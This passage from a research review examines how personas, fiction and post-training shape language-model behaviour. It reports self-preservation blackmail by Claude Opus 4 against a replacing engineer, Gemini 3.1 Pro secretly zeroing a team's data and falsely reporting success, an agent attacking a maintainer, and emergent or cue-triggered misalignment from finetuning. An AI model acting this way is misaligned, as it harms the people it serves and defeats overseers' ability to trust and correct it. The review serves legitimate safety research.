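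Evidence from the same paper suggests that the Assistant also pulls a model back. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker in illegal financial information and answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions about doing research as a hobby investor. Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the samples. The model's tie to the Assistant is loose in that a single message can move it either way, but it is also fairly strong, because ordinary requests for help restore the Assistant without anyone asking for it.

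The conclusion also depends on how much of a character one direction can represent. Angels and demons have nearly the same position on the axis, so it misses an important difference between them. In ordinary chat, all the components of persona space combined explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, although much of the rest probably concerns the subject and grammar of the text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical treatment of the same findings, also holds that one dimension can't capture the differences between personas. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that recovering most of the persona information in three small chat models took about ten directions.

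Even several straight lines may be too simple to describe how personas are arranged. According to *PersonaManifold* (2026), personas in three small models lie on a curved surface with between 15 and 23 dimensions, where professional roles form dense clusters and fictional characters do not. If so, personas that are far from the Assistant can have little in common with each other. A model could also be near the Assistant on the axis but have moved far in another direction, as the finetuned models in *Social Priors* may have done.

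Evidence also suggests that a model keeps much of the Assistant while it plays someone else. Danilov and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B play a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. All four roles shared many features with the Assistant. In each role, a feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of conversations. Characters in stories that the model wrote had almost none of the Assistant's features, although role-play and story-writing both involved immersion.

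In the role-play conversations, a user talked to the character, often about feelings, while the stories had no such user. Some of the shared features may therefore have more to do with answering a person than with being the Assistant. That explanation works less well for a feature that represents Gemma as a language model made by Google, which was active in 11% to 68% of conversations, depending on the role. None of the four characters was a villain, and the model was small, so these results may not hold for a much larger model playing a demon.

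The Assistant's preferences can affect text that the model writes as the user. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) follows up the coin-flip experiment that Marks, Lindsey and Olah ran on Claude. Most of the post-trained models tested tended to continue a user's message with the coin-flip outcome that led to a harmless task. They probably did not learn this from examples of real users, because safety training contains many harmful requests and would teach a model to expect more of them. The Assistant therefore seems to influence more of the model than a character that the model plays only when asked.

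So a model is only loosely tied to the Assistant, in that a prompt can easily change how it behaves, but much of the Assistant may still be active inside a model that has taken on a role. Lu and colleagues showed the loose tie in models that were already behind the frontier when the study appeared, and that either had no training in extended reasoning or had reasoning switched off. Developers may have tied newer models to the Assistant more tightly, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement on a commercial model whose activations they can't read. Outsiders can more easily follow up the difference that Danilov and colleagues found between role-play and stories. If story characters really do lack the Assistant's features, a safety test that only assigns roles could underestimate what the same model will write in a story.

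## Do stories about AI affect how a model acts as itself?

A model that plays a villain at a user's request is less worrying than one that acts like a villain during ordinary work, when nobody has asked for fiction. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from Anthropic's tests of agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent harms the people it works for in order to reach a goal or protect itself.

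### The blackmail tests

In May 2025, Anthropic's testers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. According to Fortune (2025), the model read company emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and it attempted blackmail in most runs.

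The following month, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published a larger set of tests on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. According to The Decoder, the models worked as email agents in simulated companies, with access to sensitive data and no human checking what they sent. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* later reported that Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail at rates of up to 96%.

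The researchers warned readers not to treat such rates as forecasts. Their experiments "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), whereas a real workplace usually offers other options. So the 96% is not an estimate of how often a deployed agent would blackmail someone, though it does show that a model trained to be harmless would do so under some conditions, without anyone assigning it a villain's role.

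*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer version of Anthropic's account, gives an example of the reasoning that often came before the blackmail. The model's assigned goal was to serve American interests. It raised the moral objection without help, noting that its plan could count as blackmail, but decided to go ahead because it couldn't serve American interests after the company shut it down.

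### When the model says that it is real

According to thezvi's blog post *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it stated that it was really deployed, but only 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was being evaluated. Both rates are far below the 96% maximum, so that figure must come from a different version of the test.

Models may behave better when they treat a scenario as a test, in which case safety tests will underestimate misconduct. These runs don't establish that, because the researchers didn't control which ones the model treated as real. Whatever made it suspicious in some runs may also have made it cautious.

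A safety test and a story are artificial in different ways. This helps explain why the safe runs here were the ones in which the model recognised the situation as artificial, even though a story frame usually makes harmful output more likely in role-play. The Assistant is the subject of a safety test and has learned how to behave in one, whereas a character in a thriller takes the thriller's world to be real. If Opus 4 was in effect continuing a thriller about an office AI, then "this is a real deployment" is what that AI would say. The 55% may therefore include runs in which the statement was part of the performance.

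Newer results don't show the same pattern. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in new simulations. In one, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company whose team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The message history showed that the agent had already objected and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the team's data with zeros so that the procedure would do nothing, reported a successful run, and admitted the change only when the lead asked pointed questions.

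Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. It hid its sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it suspected a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. These samples are too small to show a difference, but there is no sign of the large drop that Opus 4 showed. Gemini also suspected a test more often than any other model, and Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that the suspicion and the sabotage have a common source.

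That simulation gave the agent a part to play, with two months of history, a reputation as the team's unofficial technical lead and a grievance. Gemini had to read the old messages to find out who it was supposed to be. This makes it harder to say the model was acting as itself, although a real company could easily give an agent the same kind of history.

The other 11 models hid an intervention only once in 220 runs, but many of them interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, which never blackmails anyone in the older test, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team. The researchers built the scenario by searching for failures, mostly with two of the models, so the rates shouldn't be used to rank the models. But they show that a perfect score on the blackmail test is a poor guide to how a model will act in a new situation.

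Lynch and colleagues also mention an incident outside any simulation. A volunteer who maintains a software library rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This resembles the blackmail scenario, but we don't know what led the agent to do it.

### Why Anthropic suspects a story

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it. The blackmail might have carried over from other training, such as training in skills. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

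They now think the third explanation is largely right. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety examples were chats, with no tools for sending email or running software. The company also ran a smaller, safety-focused version of its post-training on a smaller model. Misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off, but it should have risen with more post-training if post-training were the cause.

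This evidence is about the general source of the misconduct, not stories in particular. Kutasov and colleagues go further and suggest that Claude took the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. They think it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction. Shanahan and his co-authors made a similar suggestion about base models in 2023.

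Their most direct evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The facts, goal and temptation stayed the same, so the assigned goal can't explain the difference. The name Claude seems to trigger some of the safety training that Anthropic attached to it. But the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so it wasn't misbehaving only because it thought it was someone else.

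The name effect doesn't show that science fiction is to blame, either. A model could have learned from crime novels, news reports or history books that cornered agents resort to blackmail. To test the role of science fiction, someone would have to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their training data includes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) nevertheless presents Anthropic as having traced the cause. Anthropic has offered a hypothesis, after studying its own models with data that outsiders don't have.

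Training on novels may plausibly affect the characters a model can produce. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, compared two versions of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, one trained only on Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. They found that the novels mainly affected how the model generated characters. BERT fills in missing words and is tiny by current standards, so this result is only suggestive. It also doesn't show whether such characters affect what a modern model does as the Assistant.

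### Good examples and good reasons

For Anthropic's first remedy, Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 answers in which Claude resisted the temptation and finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows average misconduct across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

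| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 22% to 15% is surprisingly small, given that the training examples closely resembled the tests and always showed the right action. To get better examples, the researchers instructed Claude to think about ethics, openness and rules while it wrote its answers, then deleted the instruction before training. In the new answers, Claude acted as before but gave more attention to its reasons, and this difference cut misconduct to about 3%.

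The advice set worked less directly. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. For example, an engineer at a power grid wonders whether automatic defences should be allowed to act without human approval. Claude has no tools, is not threatened with shutdown and has nobody to blackmail, so it never faces a temptation itself. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice did about as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

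Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their results suggest that the quality of the writing also matters a great deal. In the last step of making the advice set, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote every answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in its prompt. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, little better than with no extra training. Claude's unrevised advice presumably gave reasons too, so the rewriting may have added the constitution's particular outlook rather than ethical reasoning as such.

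Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of this test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. Because the results of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 partly reflect practice, the success of Opus 4.5 and its successors is better evidence of a general change.

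### Stories that nobody could mistake for fact

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change how the model predicts an AI will behave, before training it to be Claude. They finetuned a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution, then on a general set of chats so that it could hold a conversation. They finetuned a comparison model on only the chats. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

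The stories were clearly fictional and were not about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. The model still learned something from them that affected what it later did with a company's email, which would not have happened if it gave fiction no weight. This fits the earlier finding that finetuned models mostly ignore labels marking a text as fiction.

In larger experiments, the researchers combined stories with other documents, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% of runs to 19%. The 65% is higher than the 22% in the table because it covers only the blackmail test and comes from a model with very little safety training. A 19% blackmail rate is still not safe, and Anthropic uses these documents alongside other training.

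The mixture contained a great deal of non-fiction, so we can't credit the whole drop to fiction. For a better estimate, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to documents they were already using, and misconduct fell further, by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations. The narration described the character's thoughts as it set boundaries, stayed calm or forgave itself for a mistake. The researchers believe this portrait of good mental health helped, but they admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

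The improvement also lasted through further training. Anthropic ran reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness on versions of a smaller model trained with and without the documents. The versions that started out better were still better afterward.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which ran its own tests on its own models and used its own model to write some of the training data. The company has a commercial interest in showing that it fixed a famous problem. The report is more credible because Kutasov and colleagues also published several unfavourable results, including the failure of their first remedy, and said that they don't fully understand why the documents work. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, but they can pretrain smaller models of their own.

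### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI, including fiction about malevolent machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

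To measure misalignment, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 were drawn from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the documents' effect extended to situations they didn't cover.

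| What the model read about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | After post-training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The figures are the share of misaligned answers. Extra text about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, cutting the rate from 45% to 9%, and it worked just as well on the unmatched questions. After identical post-training, the gap between that model and the ordinary one narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. The post-training figures are for a prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless. With no such prompt, the rates were 35% and 13%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the prompt.

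The bad examples raised misalignment only slightly in the base model, and not at all on the unmatched questions. After post-training, the model trained on them was better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need a good understanding of bad behaviour before post-training can remove it. But when they added the bad examples only in the last 1 billion tokens of base training, misalignment rose to 74%, and it was still 43% after post-training. So villainous AIs in the training data can do lasting harm, but this depends heavily on when they appear in training.

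Few of the documents were conventional stories. They included science fiction passages and film summaries, but also research papers, news articles and lectures. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction alone, but it mostly failed. One set rewrote classic novels to include a loyal AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. Another contained nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both worked far less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions.

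This is the strongest evidence against a simple version of Anthropic's story hypothesis, in which any uplifting story about AI will work. But the two results can both be right, because Anthropic's stories focused on the AI's reasoning, while the AI in the rewritten novels was often a minor character in a long plot. The model in Tice and colleagues' experiment was also far smaller than Claude and may have been unable to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a question about deceiving its developers. Their successful documents also had the advantage of describing the same kinds of decision as the questions.

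The measure is limited because these models were too weak to run software or manage an inbox, so they only chose between two written options. The researchers describe the score as a measure of how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. For a base model, such a prediction is very close to a statement of fact about AI assistants, and it doesn't necessarily show what a more capable model would do with real tools.

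### A different character, or a different belief about AIs?

Stories might change a model's conduct in two ways. They might change the character it plays, making the Assistant more scrupulous, so that it behaves better even in situations no story described. Or they might change the model's predictions about the world. A model trained on many accounts of AIs accepting shutdown may simply predict that the AI in the next email thread will accept it too.

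Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Sonnet 4 might have behaved better under the name Claude because the name led it to play a better character, or because it had learned the fact that Claude behaves better than other AIs. Knowing that the stories were fictional doesn't settle which explanation is right, since fiction can also change a model's beliefs.

The belief explanation has difficulty accounting for the effects of stories that contain no AIs, since these give the model no information about how AIs behave. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The paper then tested the model in ordinary chats on other subjects. The model never gave harmful advice when the simulated user stayed polite, but it did so in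 16% of conversations when the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% after training on stories without sabotage.

Even characters' unspoken feelings affected the model's later choices. In another set of stories, people cheerfully helped with spreadsheets, while the narration hinted through their body language that they either enjoyed or disliked the work. When the researchers asked the model to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after reading about people who enjoyed such work and 16% of the time after reading about people who didn't.

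The model copied some characters more than others. In stories with both helpful and dismissive advisers, each kind had its own odd habit, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows when told not to do something. The Assistant showed the helpful adviser's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. When the researchers told the model to be dismissive, the dismissive adviser's habit became the more common one. So the model had learned both habits and associated each with a kind of person, as we would expect if stories teach a model about characters.

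The researchers think their results may conflict with the persona selection model, presumably because a human character's behavior should not be evidence about an AI Assistant. The preference for similar characters makes the conflict milder, since the Assistant may be one of many helpful characters that share traits. In most of these experiments, however, the model wrote the stories in the Assistant's turn at a user's request, which may have tied the characters to the Assistant more closely than pretraining on a novel would. Still, the researchers found similar effects in a base model trained directly on the stories.

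If resemblance matters this much, then a courteous and competent AI that turns on its crew, like HAL 9000, might influence the Assistant more than an openly hostile robot. *Story Imprinting* did not test such villains, but in its closest test, the helpful adviser's rival was a saboteur who only seemed helpful. The Assistant still adopted the honest adviser's habit more often.

Anthropic's advice set also favours the explanation based on character. It contains no examples of an AI declining to blackmail anyone, so it can't have taught the model much about what AIs do when someone threatens to replace them. The model may instead have learned what sort of adviser Claude is and applied the same scruples in the email scenario.

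*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests more directly whether changing a belief is enough. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and it can lead to emergent misalignment. As with insecure code, giving permission in the training prompt can prevent that misalignment. The researchers tried to get the same effect by finetuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. The documents did not prevent the misalignment. This shows that a belief learned from documents can fail to prevent misalignment even when permission in the prompt succeeds. The result doesn't refute the belief explanation of Anthropic's stories, because the belief concerned one kind of conduct rather than AIs in general.

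The belief explanation fits Tice and colleagues' models better. The extra documents described how AIs make decisions, and the test questions required the same kind of decision. The documents hardly changed the models' scores on broad personality traits such as agreeableness and openness, although the good examples lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy. A new character would probably have differed in more ways. For these small models, a fairly narrow expectation about AI assistants explains most of the data.

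A model may learn what Claude is like without fully taking Claude to be itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on the constitution documents answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The answers still differed after they added high-quality examples of Claude answering in line with the constitution, and they also differed in Opus 4.5.

A further experiment could better separate the two explanations. Researchers could train a model on stories about admirable AIs, then compare how it acts in the blackmail scenario with how it predicts another company's AI would act. If the stories changed the model's beliefs about AIs in general, it should also predict better behaviour from the other AI. If they changed only its own character, it should not blackmail anyone itself but should still predict that the other AI would.

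## Does post-training remove unwanted characters or change when they appear?

Anthropic's advice dataset included no examples of an AI with a reason to blackmail anyone, yet training on it made Claude much less likely to blackmail. Developers need training to generalize like this because they can't train a model on every situation it will meet. If a model learns to behave well only in the formats used in training, an unwanted character may be just as easy to produce in other formats.

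Training has *closed* the gap between a model's own voice and its characters if it reduces harmful output even in frames it never used, and has only *moved* the gap if the reduction is limited to frames it did use. Suppose a developer trains a model to leave working instructions for fraud out of short stories, and a tester then looks for them in screenplays, diaries and radio plays. If the instructions have disappeared only from short stories, the gap has moved. If they have disappeared from the other formats too, the gap has closed as far as the tester can tell.

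It is easier to show that post-training has changed when an unwanted character appears than to show that it has removed the character. If the character appears in even one screenplay, training hasn't fully removed it, but clean results in ten formats don't rule out a problem in an eleventh. Testers also need to know which formats the training covered, and AI companies rarely publish that.

The mixture formula separates how often a persona appears from what it does when it appears. In the earlier example, 72% of stories contained harm from the villain. If training made him rare in short stories but left screenplays at 72%, the gap would move. Training could close the gap by making him rare in every format, or by making him harmless in every format while he appeared as often as before. Closing the gap therefore doesn't require removing the character, and a novelist would much prefer to keep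 a villain who is menacing but gives no usable instructions.

Finetuning could also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct, which the formula doesn't describe well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this breakdown from a shift of the Assistant towards harmful characters. It proposes finetuning a model on harmful data while holding each persona's questionnaire answers close to those of the base model. If the Assistant still became harmful, the breakdown could not be the whole cause.

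### Misconduct that returns with a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment, mainly in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They asked each finetuned model a standard set of questions, then asked again with a cue that resembled the bad training data.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the other recipes were safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some to questions involving the sea. For example, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

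The researchers also used insecure code, with formatting borrowed from coding tasks as the cue. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Standard questions | With a cue from the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with helpful chats | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful chats | near zero | 0.41% |
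| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

Training on the two mixtures changed when the models behaved badly. They behaved well in ordinary chats, which their training had included, but badly when a question looked like a coding task.

The third row is more encouraging than Dubiński and colleagues suggest. They emphasise that misalignment was still ten times as common with the cue as without it. But after training on a mixture with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o had given misaligned answers about 25% of the time under the same cue. The later training used general conversations that did not imitate the cue, yet it made misaligned answers under this one cue much less common and nearly closed the gap between the rates with and without it.

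The last row qualifies the earlier finding that openly asking for insecure code during training prevents broad misbehaviour. In GPT-4.1, some of that misbehaviour returned when the test question came with a similar statement about teaching, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and shared a distinctive format. When later questions used that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour look acceptable. Their instruction presented the behaviour as role-play.

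Nine of ten inoculated models seldom or never claimed to be Hitler when the test prompt lacked the inoculation instruction, but did so almost every time when it was included. Some also did so when the prompt told them to avoid unexpected characters, though the rates varied widely between copies. A safety test without role-play would have missed the persona. A second inoculation instruction worked better, and the persona returned only with prompts very close to that instruction.

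Inoculation worked better when the model was trained on answers it had written itself. GPT-4.1 then misbehaved only under the exact training instruction, in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Including reasoning in the training data also helped. These conditions are closer to commercial reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, so the problem may be milder there.

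Some evidence comes from commercial training itself. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid et al. (2025) found that a model whose misconduct had grown out of reward hacking was misaligned in some contexts after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, cite the same work as evidence that later finetuning does not repair a model outside chat-like contexts. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that safety training focused on chat is unlikely to carry over to agents.

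### What remains inside the model

Researchers have also looked for unwanted behaviour inside models after training. For *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, a small model without chat training, and identified 128 internal components that pushed its output towards insults and obscenities. They then used direct preference optimization to make polite continuations more likely than toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

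The toxic components had hardly changed. Small adjustments elsewhere in the network had shifted its activations so that they triggered these components less often. When Lee and colleagues made just seven of them easier to trigger, the score rose to 0.458. They concluded that training had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic language without removing it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) contradict part of that explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a study of GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They gave the toxic components in each original model the activity levels those components had after training. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. Most of the fall came from small changes across the network, including stronger activity in components that opposed toxicity. But the components' weights had again barely changed, so the newer study also gives no reason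 to think that training deleted the toxic ones.

Obscene words are not a character, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found something closer to one in GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They finetuned the model on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features had become more active.

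The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the finetuned models reduced their misconduct. GPT-4o had already been through safety training, so that training had not removed the model's ability to answer as such a character. Artificially strengthening a feature can produce states that never occur in normal use, but ordinary finetuning on bad advice also strengthened this feature.

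Finetuning the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment on the main test to 0.1%. That is far too little training to erase what the model learned about villains from a large part of the web, so the finetuning more likely made an existing character less active.

How well the repair worked also depended on what the examples covered. Training on correct health advice suppressed the villain in general conversation, reducing broad misalignment to 0.5%, almost as well as training on secure code did. But the model still wrote insecure code, the habit that had first brought the villain out, more often than the model repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misconduct remained above their original levels after longer training.

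Measuring the feature might reveal a problem that ordinary questions miss. The feature became more active when only 5% of the finetuning data was bad, even though the models still scored 0% for misalignment. It was also more active in a model trained to reward hack, which scored 0% on the main test but deceived people more in other tests. However, an auditor might not know what kind of misconduct to look for, as Wang and colleagues did.

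Two later studies support the idea that such characters come from pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a set of persona directions before any harmful finetuning, which avoids the risk of mistaking a pattern found in a bad model for the cause of its behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

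### Training that carries over to new settings

A character that remains inside a model may do little harm if training keeps it inactive in new situations. The best recent evidence for this comes from *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), in which the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B wrote its own safety training data. The model used principles adapted mainly from Claude's constitution to write 7,137 pairs of ethical dilemmas. The dilemmas in each pair differed in one important fact, such as whether an agent had permission to act. The model answered them with the principles in its prompt, graded its answers and was trained on the best ones.

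All of this training used single questions and answers, but the researchers also tested the model as an agent on tasks with several steps. Its average rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8% in scenarios where an email agent facing replacement could blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests using tools, the score fell only from 22.6 to 14.8. The model still completed harmless versions of those tasks about as well as before.

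Chat training nearly closed the first gap and closed about a third of the second, judged by the closed-or-moved test. The invented dilemmas probably had more in common with the email scenarios, where the model has to weigh its own goals against other people's interests. Most of the improvement did not require the pairs of dilemmas. A simpler method, having the model answer ordinary prompts it had written itself with the principles in view, reduced misconduct in the email scenarios to 11.6%.

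Good conduct may be inherently harder to generalise than bad conduct. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that learned from a safe teacher with models that learned from one that ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks easily, but the models with the safe teacher were considerably worse at applying what they had learned to new tasks. The paper argues that this is because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. Deleting a file may be helpful in one task and disastrous in another, but an agent that ignores safety can treat both tasks alike.

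Improvements from post-training may not survive further training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents kept 84% of their improvement in safety after further training to be more helpful. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a 26-question test, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The original comparison was uneven because the documents contained far more text than the answers, but the loss suggests that later training can suppress good values as well as villains.

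None of these experiments measured harm in fiction. Zhang and colleagues always tested the model as itself, without asking it to play a villain. To find out whether such training closes the gap for characters, researchers would have to run both the trained model and the original through many unfamiliar kinds of story and compare how much usable harmful content each produces.

### Do weaker villains show that training changed them?

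If post-training had changed the villains themselves, models might play them badly even in stories that allow wickedness. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They range from moral paragons such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king from *Game of Thrones*. Each model received a character profile and a scene, and had to continue the scene in character.

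Another language model looked for inconsistencies between the performance and the character's traits, and rated each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

where *D* is the sum of those ratings, *D_m* is the highest single rating and *T* is the number of times the character spoke. The last term compensates for longer performances having more room for mistakes.

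| Character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

These scores don't suggest that post-training removed the villains. The difference between paragons and villains is 0.59 points, about what a character would lose by making one more minor mistake. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, scored 2.96.

The authors suspect that safety training suppresses the behaviour villain roles require, and this explains some of the results. Models had particular trouble with manipulative and deceitful characters and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression, perhaps because training that rewards honesty makes deceit harder to write. Models with strong safety training also played villains especially badly.

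The drop from flawed but good characters to egoists was 0.43, while the drop from egoists to villains was only 0.09. If models were mainly avoiding harm, the second drop should be the largest, because villains set out to hurt people. The models seem to have more difficulty with selfishness than with malice. This difficulty could still be an effect of post-training, which teaches a model to put the user's needs first. It would also fit the evidence that much of the Assistant stays active during role-play, because an egoist with the Assistant's habits would keep being considerate.

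The models may also just be worse at playing these characters. A convincing schemer has to say one thing while wanting another, which is harder to write than sincere kindness. The judge was also a language model and may have had trouble recognising well-written deceit. The same pattern appeared with both first-person and third-person prompts, so that choice of wording does not explain it.

Yi and colleagues compared finished chat models with each other, which can't show what post-training changed. A better test would give the same roles to a base model and its post-trained version. If the base model wrote much better villains, post-training would be the likely cause of the difference. Even then, the post-trained model's villains could be less convincing without being less harmful.

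### Removing material before pretraining

If post-training mostly leaves unwanted abilities in place, developers could instead try to keep a model from acquiring them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, some with the relevant documents and some without.

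Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. One version removed all of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the stricter of two tests of this knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Finetuning the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text taught them little of the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless finetuning on Wikipedia text undid the post-training safeguards that the researchers used for comparison, but it did not restore what the filter had removed.

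Filtering the training data is the clearest example of removal, since it left little suppressed knowledge for finetuning to revive. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Adding a post-training safeguard made this harder, but every combination failed when testers both finetuned the model and supplied the information.

### Why a character is harder to filter than a topic

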